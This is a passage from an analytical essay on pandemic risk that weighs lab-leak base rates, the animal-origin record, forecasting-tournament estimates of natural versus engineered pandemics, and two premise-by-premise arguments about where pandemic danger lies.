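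The figures look too high. At 2.5% annual growth, a decade of new research would equal only about 28% of all earlier research. One past pandemic then implies an expected 0.4 or so pandemics in the next decade, and about a 30% chance of at least one. The published results seem to require growth of around 6% a year. When the author ran the model as if from 1977, it gave a more than 90% chance of two or more accidental pandemics by the present, but COVID-19 is the only candidate since then.

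### Whether a laboratory has ever produced a new human disease

People who doubt a laboratory origin for COVID-19 sometimes appeal to the much longer record of how earlier human diseases began. Morris, in *Prior Infections*, argues that every new human pathogen ever identified came from animals, including measles, plague, HIV, Ebola and SARS. By this argument, a laboratory origin would be an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

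The record is impressive, but it depends partly on the definition. Morris counts a pathogen as new only if it has newly established itself in humans, which leaves out known pathogens that escape or return, such as the old influenza virus that caused the 1977 pandemic. This definition is reasonable for studying where new diseases come from. But Morris also writes that COVID-19 would be the first laboratory leak of any kind to cause a pandemic, and a count limited to new pathogens can't support that claim. Morris lists three papers on the 1977 pandemic in the references but never mentions it in the argument.

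An animal origin also doesn't rule out a laboratory accident, because a laboratory worker can catch an unaltered animal virus. The list of diseases that came from animals is strong evidence against the idea that people invent new diseases from nothing. It is weaker evidence against an accident with a collected virus, because for most of the diseases listed, no laboratory could have held the pathogen before the disease emerged.

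Morris adds that real laboratory outbreaks follow one of two recognisable patterns. Either people fall ill downwind of a plant, as in Sverdlovsk and Lanzhou, or a worker falls ill and doctors quickly identify a known pathogen, as with SARS. COVID-19 fits neither pattern. But leaks that fit are the easiest to confirm, so a list of confirmed leaks will contain few others. The 1977 pandemic had no identified infected worker and no cluster of cases around a building.

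A base rate can still be a sensible starting point for judging a particular outbreak. Suppose 30 new pathogens had appeared since laboratories began storing viruses, none from a laboratory. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to estimate such chances, adds one imaginary natural case and one imaginary laboratory case, giving a 1 in 32 chance that the next pathogen comes from a laboratory.

Suppose the next outbreak first appears in a city where a laboratory studies the pathogen's close relatives. If laboratory outbreaks nearly always start in such cities and natural ones do so one time in 20, the location multiplies the odds of a laboratory origin by 20, raising its probability to 39%. If the early cases also cluster around a live-animal market, and such clustering is ten times as likely after a natural origin, the probability falls back to about 6%.

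All of these inputs are invented, and the real dispute is over what they should be. Morris gives a good reason to think that "one time in 20" is too low for Wuhan. A disease of moderate severity can pass unnoticed in the countryside until it reaches a crowded city with the equipment to identify it, and cities like that tend to have virus laboratories. The perfect record of animal origins sets only the starting odds for COVID-19, and this kind of argument can change the answer.

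### What the forecasts rest on

Several groups have estimated the probability of natural and engineered pandemics at extreme severities. The best documented estimates come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose participants included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Williams reports the median answers in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The table compares them with the 2008 Oxford conference survey and Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*.

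| Forecast | Outcome | Natural | Engineered | Engineered ÷ natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Human extinction by 2100 | 0.05% | 2% | 40 |
| Ord, 2020 | Extinction or permanent collapse within a century | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | About 330 |
| Tournament, biorisk experts | Extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 6 |
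| Tournament, biorisk experts | At least 10% of people die, by 2100 | 0.85% | 3% | 3.5 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | At least 10% of people die, by 2100 | 1% | 0.8% | 0.8 |

All the forecasters in the table thought engineered pathogens were more likely than natural ones to end humanity. But the superforecasters thought a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity was slightly more likely to be natural than engineered.

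Most of the disagreement between the tournament's experts and superforecasters is about how bad an engineered pandemic could get, for which no base rate exists. Their median estimates of the chance that an engineered pathogen kills a tenth of humanity differ by less than a factor of four. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for this catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought extinction was once the catastrophe had begun. The result is about one in three for the experts and about one in 80 for the superforecasters.

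These estimates have much less support than their precision suggests. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, and the organisers had recruited partly among people who already worked on existential risk. The organisers didn't invite discussion or written reasons on the extinction questions, because they feared the answers might help someone build a weapon, so nobody can check the reasoning behind the 1%. After the tournament, both groups cut their estimates of extinction from natural pathogens about tenfold. The superforecasters made a similar cut for engineered pathogens, but the experts raised theirs slightly.

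The tournament did collect reasons for forecasts of a milder outcome, a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. Most teams began from a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which would imply a 20–24% chance by 2100. For non-engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' final forecast was 3.6% and the biorisk experts' was 8.1%. They mostly attributed the reduction to vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance, and one team added that few people are now as isolated as the victims of many of the worst past epidemics.

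Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that the organisers of the Oxford survey did not test how well respondents judged probabilities or correct for who chose to answer. Ord bases his low estimate of natural risk on humanity's long survival, and his estimate for engineered pandemics on his judgement about future technology and the people who might misuse it.

Other methods give far lower figures for engineered pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also extrapolated from past terrorist attacks, in which an attack with ten times the death toll is about a third as likely. If there is one biological attack a year, and one in ten of those that kill more than five billion people leads to extinction, the risk is about 1 in 700,000 a year. The Oxford figure of 2% by 2100 is about 1 in 4,500 a year. Their lowest estimate for research on dangerous pathogens was 1 in 60 million a year. The paper's estimates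 of roughly the same danger therefore differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

"Engineered" is also a poor substitute for "laboratory-related", because the tournament divided pathogens by whether anyone had genetically engineered them. An unaltered virus that escaped from a laboratory freezer would be grouped with natural pathogens, while a deliberate attack with a modified virus would count as engineered even if it involved no laboratory accident.

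Forecasters have more evidence for estimating how often pandemics will occur when they are of a size that people have already experienced. Madhav and colleagues simulated the coming year 100,000 times, with epidemics of influenza and new coronaviruses that begin in animals. They left out laboratory accidents and deliberate releases.

| Deaths worldwide | Chance per year | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
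| At least 1 million | 6.3% | 80% |
| At least 10 million | 4.2% | 66% |
| At least 100 million | 0.6% | 14% |

In their simulations, even the once-in-1,000-years pandemic killed about 220 million people, or 2.8% of humanity. The 1.4% of events that killed more than 50 million people caused 68% of all deaths. The researchers warn that the model is least reliable for the most extreme events, because governments might respond far more forcefully than assumed, or society might collapse.

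The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a million people in a single year within ten years. It started from four such pandemics in the past century: influenza in 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. Four in 100 years gives a 34% chance per decade (1 − 0.96¹⁰), which the forecasters lowered because medicine has improved. If COVID-19 came from a laboratory, the natural starting rate falls to 26% per decade and the laboratory rate rises from zero to about 10%.

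The same group gave 2.4% for an unintentional biological or chemical disaster of that size. Only three forecasters answered, and their answers ranged from 0.8% to 10%. The category also includes bad drugs and contaminated food, so the figure is not an estimate for laboratory pandemics.

Tournament participants were asked more directly about laboratories when they predicted how many escapes would each kill at least 1,000 people by 2050. The median was 0.5 among biorisk experts and 0.68 among superforecasters. Both work out to about 2% a year, close to the rate from counting 1977 as the only such event in the 45 years before the tournament.

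For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in 2025 how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had already done. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey in which the median was again 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after a trial in which AI models from mid-2025, now well behind the best available, gave novices no significant help with laboratory tasks.

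The experts' forecasts of 0.2% or 0.3% a year are low compared with the historical record. If the 1977 pandemic killed more than 100,000 people, as most estimates suggest, there has been at least one such event in about 50 years, a rate of about 2% a year. The experts may think that laboratories have become much safer, or may give little weight to a single case from the Cold War. Either view is defensible, but the forecasts and the simplest base rate differ about sevenfold even on how often people cause large epidemics.

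### Arguments A and B, premise by premise

In Argument A, the extinct species are evidence that nature is the main source of pandemic danger. The claim that disease has driven species extinct (A1) is true if "driven" means "contributed to". Good evidence that disease was the main cause exists for only a few species, such as the sharp-snouted day frog. The claim that every pathogen was natural (A2) is also true in the sense that nobody had deliberately altered any of them, although people had carried most of them to the species they infected.

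A2 can't support a comparison with laboratories, because hardly any of the extinct species were ever near a laboratory. Road deaths in 1850 similarly can't show whether cars are safer than horses, because there were no cars on the roads. The step from animals to humans (A3) is weaker still, because most of the extinct species had small ranges and none had medicine.

Argument A's conclusion is still right about how pandemics have usually started, since four or five of the six respiratory pandemics since 1918 were natural. This evidence comes from human pandemics and does not depend on Bd infections in frogs.

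Argument B uses the rarity of such extinctions as evidence of the danger from laboratories. The claim that natural pathogens have hardly ever driven a species extinct (B1) is true of mammals but not of amphibians, since one fungus may have wiped out dozens of amphibian species. The inference that humans are fairly safe from natural disease (B2) is reasonable, though humanity's own survival supports it better than the animal record does. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* uses both kinds of evidence to argue that a natural pandemic is unlikely to cause human extinction. Both kinds come from a past in which diseases travelled more slowly.

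The argument then depends on whether people can make something worse than nature does (B3), and there is evidence that they might. Scientists have rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus and horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from their genetic sequences. Nobody can yet make "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, but in 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating them. 80,000 Hours explains that immune systems might fail to recognise them and that they would have few natural predators.

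There are also reasons to doubt that an engineered pathogen could kill everyone. When Ron Fouchier's team adapted bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, none of the six ferrets infected through the air died. Changing one trait of a virus often weakens another. Someone trying to build a pathogen that kills everyone could hardly test it without being noticed, and the pathogen would then have to get past every quarantine and past vaccines made with the same improving technology. The number of extinct species does not affect these arguments, which are about biology and human motives.

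Even if all three of argument B's premises are true, the danger from laboratories could still be small. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in a billion from natural disease and 1 in 100 million from laboratories and engineering. Laboratories and engineering would then account for 91% of a negligible risk. People often mistake argument B, which is about where most of the danger lies, for a claim about how much danger there is.

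It also treats accidents and attacks as one source. 80,000 Hours suspects that deliberate misuse is more dangerous, because an attacker could choose the deadliest pathogen and the worst place to release it. That would make B mostly an argument about weapons. B is much weaker for the one kind of laboratory pandemic that most specialists accept has happened, in which a stored influenza virus got out and proved milder than several that had emerged naturally.
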